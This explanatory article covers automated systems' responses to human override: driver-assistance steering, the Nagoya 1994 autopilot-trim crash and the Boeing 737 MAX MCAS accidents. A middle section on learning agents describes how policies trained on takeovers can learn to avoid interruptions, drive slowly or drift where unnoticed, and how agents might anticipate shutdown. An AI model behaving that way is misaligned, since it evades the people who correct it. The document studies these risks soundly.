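# When a system's response to human override becomes a hazard: autopilots, driver assistance and learning agents

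## What an override is and how a system can respond to it

An override is any action, by a person or by another machine, that replaces or blocks what an automated system was about to do. Pilots override autopilots, drivers override the software that steers and brakes their cars, and programmers interrupt AI agents during a task. They usually do it to prevent harm, but the system's behaviour during and after the override can also cause harm.

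Suppose a driver on a motorway has switched on lane centring, which uses cameras and other sensors to steer the car toward the middle of its lane. In the lane to the right, a pickup is towing a trailer whose wheels are on the dividing line. The driver turns the steering wheel slightly to the left to get more room.

For the first half-second or so, the driver's hands and the car's steering motor both act on the wheel. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that resist strongly at this point and then give way quickly as the driver keeps turning. Within another second, lane centring has either stayed on or stopped steering. It stays on in the Ford and Nissan systems studied, letting the driver choose a position within the lane, and stops steering in the Tesla and General Motors (GM) systems. Passing the trailer takes perhaps five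 seconds more, and then the driver relaxes.

The cars differ again at this point, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The Ford and the Nissan are still steering, while the Tesla will not steer until the driver switches the function back on. The GM car can start steering again by itself, sometimes after a lag, but only once the driver has brought it back to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

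The handover boundary is the seconds before, during and after control passes between person and system, in either direction. This driver crossed it when taking the wheel and again when relaxing, and the second crossing is the surprising one. Mueller and colleagues showed 1,260 owners of the four makes a video of a similar gentle manoeuvre and asked what their own car would do. Most owners in every group said the system would stay on. Only a small minority thought it would switch off completely, as Tesla's does. A Tesla owner who relaxes beside the trailer may therefore be relying on a system that has switched off.

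Engineers call this mode confusion, a person's mistaken belief about which automated functions are active or what they will do next. A mode is a state of the system in which certain functions run and others do not. A driver can also make the opposite mistake, thinking the support is off, and the car then steers before the driver is ready. Some designers argue that switching the support off at the driver's touch avoids this confusion. The owners' answers count against that argument, although a survey of beliefs does not measure how often a wrong belief leads to a swerve.

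In the same survey, owners of systems that stay on when the driver steers were 40 per cent less likely than owners of systems that switch off to say they would pass the trailer with both hands off the wheel, and 48 per cent less likely when the trailer was weaving. IIHS suggests that people may grow tired of reactivating a system that switches off whenever they steer. If so, a system's response to one override affects whether the driver overrides it again.

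### Who is driving, and in which mode

A takeover is an override in which a person temporarily takes control. A disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the person or the system initiates it. The two often but not always happen together. In all four makes, pressing the accelerator overrides the system only until the driver releases it, whereas pressing the brake ends the support until the driver reactivates it.

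How much a takeover demands of a person depends on what the person was doing beforehand. With driver assistance, the driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible, even while the car steers and keeps its distance. With automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task within stated limits, such as certain roads or weather, and the driver may attend to something else. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, draws this line in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), its regulation on driver assistance. (The regulation uses "driver disengagement" for an inattentive driver, a different thing from the disengagement of a system.)

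Under the UNECE regulation, a system that is on may be active, meaning that it is helping to control the car, or in stand-by, meaning that it is producing no control output. A driver who knows only that the system is on can't tell whether it is active, so the regulation requires the car to tell the driver which state applies. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reported that in January 2026 delegates endorsed a new version of the regulation that permits features the earlier text had restricted.

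### Designed and learned responses

Engineers decided in advance what each of those four cars would do when a driver turned the wheel. A designed response of this kind exists as a rule in the software or hardware, and an investigator with access can find it. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 gives a good idea of what such rules look like:

- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.
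- If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control yields and must not resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- If the driver accelerates harder than the system, speed control yields too, but afterwards it must resume.

So one pedal leaves the car waiting for the driver and the other brings the automation back unasked.

A learned response comes from a policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, rather than from a line of code written for that response. The policy is often a neural network. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, sometimes many millions, until its output matches recorded examples or earns more reward, a number that scores each step. If such a policy steers back against a driver's hands, training produced that behaviour, perhaps without anyone choosing it or even knowing of it.

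At Nagoya in 1994, an autopilot trimmed an airliner against its pilots because engineers had built it to behave that way. The crash is strong evidence about that rule, since every aircraft with the same equipment will do the same thing in the same conditions. It is no evidence that a trained system will learn to resist the people who correct it. Showing that requires training policies with and without overrides, or with overrides handled in different ways, and comparing the results. Most of the evidence on learned responses therefore comes from experiments.

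A crash involving a trained system usually doesn't show by itself that training was at fault. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that learned and engineered components often share the work within one machine. A neural network may choose the path while hand-written code sets how much force a driver needs to override the steering. A safety filter may also override the system automatically, replacing actions it judges unsafe. Gao and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to attribute violations separately to the learned policy and to the safeguards around it, and warn that an operator's intervention suggests a cause without confirming it. Even if the policy were proven to have made an error, it could remain unclear whether it had learned that error from earlier overrides.

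### Three ways a takeover can enter training

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car that drifts toward the kerb on its right. For three seconds the policy keeps steering almost straight. When the tyre is a hand's breadth from the kerb, the driver grabs the wheel, steers left, holds the car in mid-lane for a few seconds and lets go. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected logs of driver takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities for *Improving While Deployed*. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver stepped in, and the logs include a near miss with a kerb on a curved ramp. What a policy learns from such a log depends on how developers use the log.

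Developers can treat a driver's takeover as a demonstration and train the policy to do what the driver did in the recorded situation. A policy that copies only good driving still makes small errors, which carry it into situations missing from its training data, where it makes larger ones. Takeovers add examples of how to recover from such situations, which ordinary driving data rarely contain.

The driver demonstrated a rescue, but the better lesson was to steer slightly left two seconds sooner. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that training only on the period after the takeover yields policies with thin safety margins. Copying the earlier seconds as well, without repairing them, would teach the policy to drift and then swerve. The model that Ren and colleagues worked on plans six seconds ahead, so its recorded "correct answer" one second before the takeover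 consists of one second of drifting and five of human correction. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. If the car was moving right to give a cyclist room, copying the driver's correction discourages a sound manoeuvre. In Ren and colleagues' tests, copying the unrepaired recordings still improved the driving model, but by less than half as much as training on targets they had repaired.

A system can also use the same recording by ignoring how the driver steered and treating the takeover as a penalty to avoid. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can over time, then spreads that penalty to earlier steps. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second and each step of delay shrinks a future reward by 1 per cent. If nothing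 can now prevent the takeover, a moment *k* steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about −0.90 one second ahead and −0.74 three seconds ahead. Steering left early enough to avoid the takeover has a value of 0. The policy can thus learn the early correction that the driver never demonstrated. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to stay out of such situations, which copying the braking would not teach it.

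The method assumes that people tend to take over when the policy is performing badly. If a nervous driver instead grabs the wheel beside every parked car, the policy learns to avoid parked cars. A deeper worry is that the penalty is for the takeover, not for drifting towards the kerb, so any behaviour that makes takeovers rarer scores well. Staying in the lane does that, but so would driving very slowly (unless the driver also takes over when the car is slow) or drifting only when the driver is unlikely to notice. Whether training produces either of these last two behaviours has to be tested by experiment.

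Developers may also do nothing special about a takeover, in which case it enters training as an unmarked part of the environment. Suppose the policy chooses "straight on" but the driver steers the car left. The data don't distinguish the driver's steering from the effects of the road or the wind, so heading for the kerb appears to lead safely back to mid-lane. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, avoid this confusion by distinguishing the action a policy selects from the action carried out. They warn that a policy should not learn to rely on being rescued if the supervisor who keeps it on the road in training will later be absent. Such reliance is called dependence, meaning that the policy needs its overrider in order to act safely or succeed.

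An unmarked override can also teach avoidance. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut down the robot outside and carry it in, so it earns 0. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The shutdown wasn't meant as a punishment, but the robot learned from the lost reward as though shutdown were part of the job. Similarly, if every takeover ends the trip and forfeits the reward for arriving, the drifting car may learn to avoid the street.

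Leaving overrides unmarked can be reasonable if a safety filter will stay in the car for good, because a policy trained with the filter then reflects how the car will actually behave. Much also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt show that some algorithms ignore overrides entirely, while others learn to avoid overrides that reduce reward. Training schemes can also mix these uses. Ren and colleagues train a system to copy human corrections and a separate scoring model to give lower scores to the paths that led to takeovers.

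Orseau and Armstrong's remedy aims for safe interruptibility, which means that an agent does not learn from interruptions during training to avoid or seek them. This is narrower than corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who do it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also want a corrigible system to repair its own off switch, or at least report that it is broken, and to make sure that any new agents it creates are correctable too. The two properties differ when an agent can foresee an interruption. Yudkowsky (2017) observes in *Interruptibility* that safe interruptibility governs only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not cover an agent that expects one and acts before it happens. Lane centring does not raise this problem because it cannot anticipate its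 driver's override and plan for it.

### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to an airliner's autopilot and to a neural network.

- What does the system do at the override? It may yield, resist, switch off or carry on with part of its job. Stopping is not automatically the safe choice, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.
- What does it retain? Speed control may keep its set speed through a press of the accelerator. A learned policy may keep a change in its parameters, which developers can then send to a whole fleet.
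- What does it do when control returns? It may wait for a command or start again by itself, perhaps from a position or speed that the person did not expect.
- What can the person see? A dashboard can show whether lane centring is active, though most Tesla and GM owners in the survey still misjudged how theirs responds to steering. No dashboard shows what a policy has learned from earlier takeovers, and finding that out takes tests.

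## Nagoya 1994: an autopilot that trimmed against its pilots

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled and crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The autopilot had responded to a pilot's push on the controls as its designers intended. When the investigators ran the recorded speeds and attitudes through a computer simulation of the automatic flight system, the simulated tail movement agreed well with the flight recorder data.

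Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower an airliner's nose. The elevators are hinged flaps that move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that a motor can tilt as a whole. Tilting the stabiliser is called trimming, and pilots normally do it until they no longer have to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. On the A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabiliser by one degree affects the nose far more than moving the elevators by one degree.

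### From the go-around lever to the stall

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, with both autopilots off. At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the aircraft up to abandon a landing and climb. The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and fingers gripping the knob move in the direction that triggers it. Engine thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off and drifted above its descent path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to return to the descent path.

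At 20:14:18 one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Investigators could not establish which pilot did so, or whether the other knew. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots began commanding a climb. The crew may have wanted landing mode, which would have guided the aircraft down to the runway. But pressing the landing-mode button did not cancel a go-around. A pilot first had to select other modes, both for direction and for climb or descent. The captain twice remarked that go-around mode was on, and between those remarks he told the first officer to push harder.

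In about 18 seconds the autopilot tilted the stabiliser from −5.3 degrees to −12.3, close to its nose-up limit. The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

Eight seconds after the disconnection, the speed was down to 127 knots and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 11.5 degrees. That triggered alpha floor, a protection against stalling that automatically applies full thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. The captain took over at 20:15:03, pushed the wheel fully forward and pulled the thrust back, but the nose kept rising. At 20:15:11 he gave up the landing and called for go-around thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and hit the ground at 20:15:45,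 a hundred seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

The flight recorder's figures show how the two tail surfaces moved apart. The altitudes are altimeter readings, so at 500 feet the aircraft was about 360 feet above the ground.

| Time | Altitude (feet) | Stabiliser (negative is nose-up) | Elevator, nose-down | Nose above horizon | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 | −5.3° | 0.3° | 4.0° | Go-around lever triggered |
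| 20:14:18 | 1,040 | −5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | Autopilots on |
| 20:14:37 | 880 | −12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | Stabiliser stops moving |
| 20:14:49 | 700 | −12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | Autopilots off |
| 20:14:57 | 570 | −12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° | Stall protection adds thrust |
| 20:15:03 | 510 | −12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | Captain takes over |
| 20:15:11 | 600 | −12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | Captain calls for go-around |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 | −7.4° | 11.3° | 43.8° | Top of the climb |

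### Why the push hid the imbalance

On this aircraft, a firm push in go-around mode disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the elevators but left the automatic trim running. The first officer controlled the elevators while the autopilot controlled the stabiliser. His push kept the aircraft from climbing, so the autopilot trimmed further nose-up, which raised the nose and led him to push harder.

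For half a minute these two actions nearly cancelled each other out. When the stabiliser reached −12.3 degrees, the nose was slightly lower than it had been on the normal approach before the lever was touched. The first officer had also reduced thrust, which helped the aircraft descend. The runway was in sight and the aircraft was heading down toward it, so the captain saw little through the windscreen to alarm him.

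The best clue to the trim movement was the force on the wheel, which only the first officer could feel. Even he could have misread it, because go-around thrust also raises the nose. Taiwan's representative to the investigation argued that this effect masked the start of the trim movement. The cockpit recorder picked up clicks of the trim switch on three occasions while the autopilots were on. The first officer was probably trying to relieve the force, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.

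An indicator between the pilots showed the stabiliser's position, and two trim wheels beside it turned when the stabiliser moved. The indicator and wheels were outside the pilots' normal field of view, in a cockpit darkened for night flying. Airbus had originally fitted a sound that warned of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. When the British authorities asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, Airbus removed it from all flight with the autopilot in command.

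For a few seconds after the autopilots were disconnected, the wheel moved more freely, the elevators went further down and the nose dropped a little. But the stabiliser stayed at −12.3 degrees, and now only the first officer's push was holding the nose down. He was already using about 10 of the roughly 14 degrees of elevator available. When he eased the pressure slightly, the nose rose again, and then the stall protection added thrust that the remaining elevator could not counter. The investigators thought the protection would have activated eventually even if he had kept pushing.

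The aircraft needed nose-down trim, and the trim switch worked again once the autopilots were off. Because the captain used it only in short bursts, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that he did not know how far the stabiliser had moved.

### Integrator windup

Control engineers know a general version of this problem as integrator windup. Many controllers respond to how large an error is and also to how long it has lasted. A car's cruise control on a hill, for example, adds up the shortfall in speed from moment to moment and opens the throttle further as the total grows. This running total is the integral term:

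*I*(*t*) = *K* ∫ *e* d*t*

Here *e* is the error and *K*, the gain, sets how fast the total builds. The method relies on the controller's output reaching the machine. If a person overrides the controller, the error persists whatever the controller commands, and the total keeps growing.

Suppose a controller with a gain of 0.5 per second is holding an aircraft's nose at a target angle, and a pilot holds the nose 2 degrees below that target for 10 seconds. The controller's running total grows by 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit per second, so it stores 10 units of nose-up command, although the error never exceeds 2 degrees. When the pilot lets go, all 10 units act at once. The total stops growing when the nose reaches the target but shrinks only while the nose is above the target, so the aircraft has to overshoot before the controller can settle. Removing all 10 units would take, for instance, 10 seconds at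 2 degrees too high.

Methods that prevent this build-up are called anti-windup. The simplest is to stop adding to the total during an override. Another, back-calculation, compares what the controller commands with what reaches the control surface and reduces the total in proportion to the difference. Suppose the pilot in the example holds the surface at zero, and each second the total loses an amount equal to its current size. It still gains 1 unit per second from the error, so it levels off at 1 unit instead of climbing to 10.

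Bumpless transfer prevents a sudden change in output when a controller takes over from a person. While the person is in control, the controller keeps adjusting its total so that its output matches the person's command. If the pilot is commanding 3 units nose-down and the controller's immediate response to the present error would be 2 units nose-up, it sets the total to 5 units nose-down. When it takes over, its output starts at the pilot's 3 units nose-down and changes gradually from there. Like anti-windup, this works only if the controller receives a measurement of what the person is doing.

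The investigators called Nagoya an out-of-trim accident. As in textbook windup, the error accumulated. A trim motor that runs for as long as an error lasts adds up that error, so the stabiliser's angle acted as the stored total. Engineers can make a total in a computer's memory reset when the controller is switched off, but a stabiliser stays where the motor left it. Textbook windup becomes dangerous when the person stops overriding the controller and it acts on the stored total, whereas at Nagoya the pilots were left with the out-of-trim stabiliser after the autopilot disengaged.

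Even so, an anti-windup rule that stopped the trim whenever a pilot overrode the elevators would have prevented the imbalance from building up. Disconnecting the whole autopilot at the first firm push would also have worked, and Airbus had already designed that change.

### Crew error or faulty design

The same conflict between pilot and trim had occurred at least three times before. In March 1985 the crew of an A300 pushed the nose down while the autopilot was holding an altitude. The stabiliser ran to its nose-up limit, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. Airbus then developed a modification, approved in 1988, that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with 15 kilograms of force. The modification did not apply in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. The aircraft that crashed at Nagoya had the modification from the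 factory, so the crew's push on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot in most other modes.

The next two incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both happened in go-around mode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes them in *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a review of the accident and its background. Over Moscow an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. The crew believed the autopilot was still on while the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and dived four times before they regained control.

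In June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin telling airlines how to modify the flight control computers so that the automatic disconnection would also work in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines received it in July. Because Airbus had marked the bulletin "recommended" and not "mandatory", China Airlines decided to modify each computer the next time it needed repair. The airline sent none for repair between the bulletin and the crash. It had sent eight in 1992, so the wait may not have looked long when it made the decision.

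Sextant Avionique, the computers' manufacturer, had arrangements in place for the modification from September 1993, but its Singapore workshop, which served China Airlines, did not start the work until December. Taiwan's representative said Sextant had earlier told the airline that it was not ready. The airline therefore had closer to four months than seven to get the modification done before the accident. Taiwan's authorities ordered the modification on 3 May 1994, after the accident, and China Airlines finished it by 7 September.

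The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, put most weight on what the pilots should have done. In comments printed with the Japanese report, it argued that every pilot learns to disconnect an automatic system that behaves unexpectedly, and that the heavy force on the wheel gave both men time to notice the problem. The flight manual cautioned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode and included a procedure for abnormal pitch that began with holding the wheel and the trim wheel firmly. The BEA noted that the Helsinki crew had recovered this way. The first officer had practised overriding the autopilot in go-around mode during simulator training in 1992. The BEA also addressed the idea of a new warning sound, arguing that too many alarms are themselves a danger.

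Taiwan's representative answered that the crew could hardly have detected the imbalance in the dark without a warning. He also disputed the finding that the captain took over too late, arguing that the captain could not feel the wheel and that the first officer had not said how hard he was pushing. The manual's caution was on the same page as a description of another function, which let pilots help the autopilot with small inputs while it lined up with the runway's guidance beams. According to Taiwan, the simulator in Thailand that the airline used for refresher training moved the trim with the pilot during an override, while the real aircraft moved it against him.

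Both commentators had a stake in the matter, since the aircraft was designed and built in France and Taiwan regulated the airline. The Commission listed twelve factors that caused the accident as a chain or in combination. Several concern the crew, including poor coordination and the captain's late takeover. Five concern the opposing trim, the missing warning, the stall protection's effect on an aircraft already out of trim, and the modification that Airbus had not made mandatory and the airline had not installed. The Commission also found that the position of the go-around lever and the unclear manual contributed to the crew's mistakes.

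The French were probably right that disconnecting the autopilot immediately and flying by hand would have prevented the accident. But the first officer disconnected it only after 31 seconds, when the stabiliser had already been at −12.3 degrees for 12 seconds. The rule "disconnect when in doubt" protects a crew only if they start to doubt early, and Airbus had removed the sound most likely to make them do so. Three earlier crews had also ended up fighting the trim, so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually confused pilots. Training could have helped, but it would have needed to teach crews to trim the aircraft back after disconnecting.

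The remedy was less disputed. Six weeks after the crash, the French bureau itself recommended a mandatory modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overrode it in landing or go-around mode.

### The rules that followed

France made the modification compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to complete it. A US directive that took effect in November allowed 60 days. The modification did not cover heights below 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission warned that a pilot holding the nose down in a go-around there could still cause the trim to run the wrong way. The French bureau said that a further directive would cover those heights.

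In 1994 the FAA also set up a human factors team to study how crews and cockpit automation work together. It drew the members from its own staff, the European aviation authorities and universities, and asked them to look beyond "flight crew error" to design, training, operations and regulation. In its 1996 report, the team identified pilot and autopilot actions that combine to put an aircraft dangerously out of trim. It also found that autopilots could produce hazardous speeds or attempt manoeuvres a pilot would not expect, and that flight manuals did not explain autopilots' capabilities and limits well enough. According to the FAA, Nagoya and other accidents and incidents involving pilots and autopilots led it to re-examine its certification policy and rewrite its rules.

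The resulting rule dates from 2006 and is section 25.1329, *Flight guidance system*, of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under paragraph (l), an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Other paragraphs require that disconnecting an autopilot in normal conditions cause no more than a minor disturbance, well within the crew's abilities to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions the disturbance may be larger, but regaining normal flight must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The system must also show its current mode, and its design must minimise confusion about what it is doing.

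The rule specifies the required outcome but not the design. Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes one acceptable way to comply and gives manufacturers two options for handling an override.

An autopilot may disconnect automatically when a pilot applies a significant force. On some aircraft, the FAA has accepted 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as significant outside the approach, and higher forces for approaches, landings and go-arounds, where an accidental disconnection is a greater nuisance. The manufacturer must then also consider what happens if a pilot pushes steadily with slightly less force than the threshold. In an example similar to Nagoya, the FAA's circular says the automatic trim should not run against the crew's override in a way that would cause unacceptable motion once the autopilot disconnects.

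Alternatively, the autopilot may stay on however hard the pilot pushes. In that case, a long override must not create a hazard, even if the pilot suddenly releases the controls. Switching the autopilot off afterwards must cause no more than a minor disturbance in normal conditions. The circular mentions small, slow and sustained forces, including those of a pilot who is trying to help the autopilot.

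The circular also says that crews should be alerted before an autopilot hands over an aircraft that is badly out of trim, a principle it calls "bark before bite". Automatic disconnection alone isn't enough, because the autopilot may have been compensating for a growing imbalance that the crew had not noticed. Displaying the mode may not be enough either. The FAA notes that mode displays in service have sometimes failed to make crews aware of a change, especially when the crews were busy. At Nagoya the captain read the display correctly but still could not get the aircraft out of go-around mode.

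Some of what trapped the Nagoya crew is still allowed. A manufacturer can meet parts of the override guidance with an alert and a crew procedure, so safety still depends on pilots recognising the problem in time. The circular also accepts a trim switch that does nothing while the autopilot is on. Paragraph (l) applies only to autopilots, so it did not cover the stabiliser automation on the Boeing 737 MAX, which ran with the autopilot off and resumed after each pilot correction.

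## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that resumed after each pilot correction

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It was central to two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, MCAS stopped as soon as a pilot used the electric trim switch, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

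Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which are larger than those of earlier 737s and have redesigned housings, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

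The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air 610 it was the left one, which engineers had fitted the day before to fix a different fault. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the flaps were up, MCAS was therefore receiving data that indicated the aircraft was close to stalling.

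### Five seconds after the switch

The override logic, as the KNKT describes it, had four steps:

1. When the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down at about 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed.
2. If a pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and the stabiliser moved the way the pilot wanted.
3. When the pilot released the switch, a five-second delay began.
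4. If the reading was still too high after the delay, MCAS issued a new command, again of up to 2.5 degrees, starting from wherever the stabiliser now was.

Boeing assumed pilots would hold the switch until the aircraft was back in balance. The software did not check whether they had, so a brief press reset MCAS just as a full correction did.

Each small correction a pilot made with the trim switch reset the function, which allowed it to activate again. A pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one activation. The KNKT lists three ways out of the cycle: leaving the switch alone, trimming back fully each time, or cutting power to the trim motor.

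Boeing had also removed an older form of override. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down electric trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610

The crew first retracted the flaps about two minutes after take-off. MCAS then ran for ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8. On the 737's scale, one unit is one degree of stabiliser, and zero is the nose-down limit. The crew soon extended the flaps again, then retracted them for good at 06:25 local time. In the remaining six and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots.

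For most of that time the captain kept up. He usually held the switch for three to seven seconds, and his corrections mostly left the trim above 5 units. At 06:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had been working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed.

| Local time | Input | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull |
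|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 06:31:19 | First officer for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 06:31:36 | First officer for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

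The first officer trimmed for two more seconds at 06:31:46. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS started again at 06:31:53, and the recording ended a second later.

A short calculation shows why the captain's corrections held the aircraft and the first officer's did not. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second. The pilots' switch was slower: early in the sequence, eight seconds of the captain's trimming raised the trim from 4.67 units to 6.27, or 0.2 degrees per second. If MCAS runs for *m* seconds and a pilot then trims for *p* seconds, the trim changes over the cycle by

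0.20*p* − 0.27*m*

To fully reverse MCAS's trim, the pilot has to hold the switch about a third longer than MCAS ran. In a typical cycle under the captain, MCAS ran for five seconds and the captain corrected for six, leaving a loss of 0.15 degrees that a slightly longer press could recover. In the first officer's first full cycle, MCAS ran for eight seconds and he trimmed for one, leaving a loss of 1.96 degrees. That would take the trim from 5.4 units to 3.44, close to the 3.5 on the flight recorder.

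The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to their total, so repeated activations could exceed it. Boeing had originally set the limit at 0.6 degrees but raised it after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed. The stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral. If pilots did not correct it, MCAS could reach the end of that range in seven activations under the original limit and two under the new one.

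The first officer mostly pulled harder instead of trimming for longer. His pull peaked at 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands. When investigators recreated the flight in Boeing's simulator, pilots who trimmed only in short presses could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. The first officer's training records showed earlier difficulty with aircraft handling, and the KNKT thought the captain's training or experience had prepared him better to see the need for sustained trim.

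Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. A false stall warning also shook the column continuously, and the noise may have masked the sound of the trim wheels turning. The crew had learned a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command, but a typical runaway is continuous. Here the movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and did not resume for five seconds.

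Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, while an off-duty pilot sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The crew recognised the problem after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. The captain then used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, and he switched the motor off again. The pilots flew on to Jakarta, trimming with a hand-turned wheel.

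After landing, the crew set the switches back to normal. The captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the shaking control column, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on other parts, and the next crew did not learn which override had worked.

### Ethiopian 302: the cost of a complete override

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and regulators ordered the airlines to give pilots written instructions on countering it. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

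Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of that movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. This time he reversed all of the second movement, but not the rest of the first. The crew then moved the switches to cutout.

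The cutout switches stopped MCAS. According to the Aviation Safety Network, its next command did not move the stabiliser. But the switches also disconnected the motor from the pilots' trim switches, and the stabiliser stayed where it was, as it had at Nagoya. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the crew had given up their quickest means of correcting it.

The pilots then had to hold the nose up with 80 to 110 pounds of force (36 to 50 kilograms). The nose rose when both men pulled and sank when only one did. The first officer tried the hand-turned trim wheel but could not move it. An early account in The Independent attributed this to the aircraft's very high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two momentary nose-up inputs that moved the stabiliser, which means the motor had power again. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down once more, and the aircraft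 pitched into its final dive.

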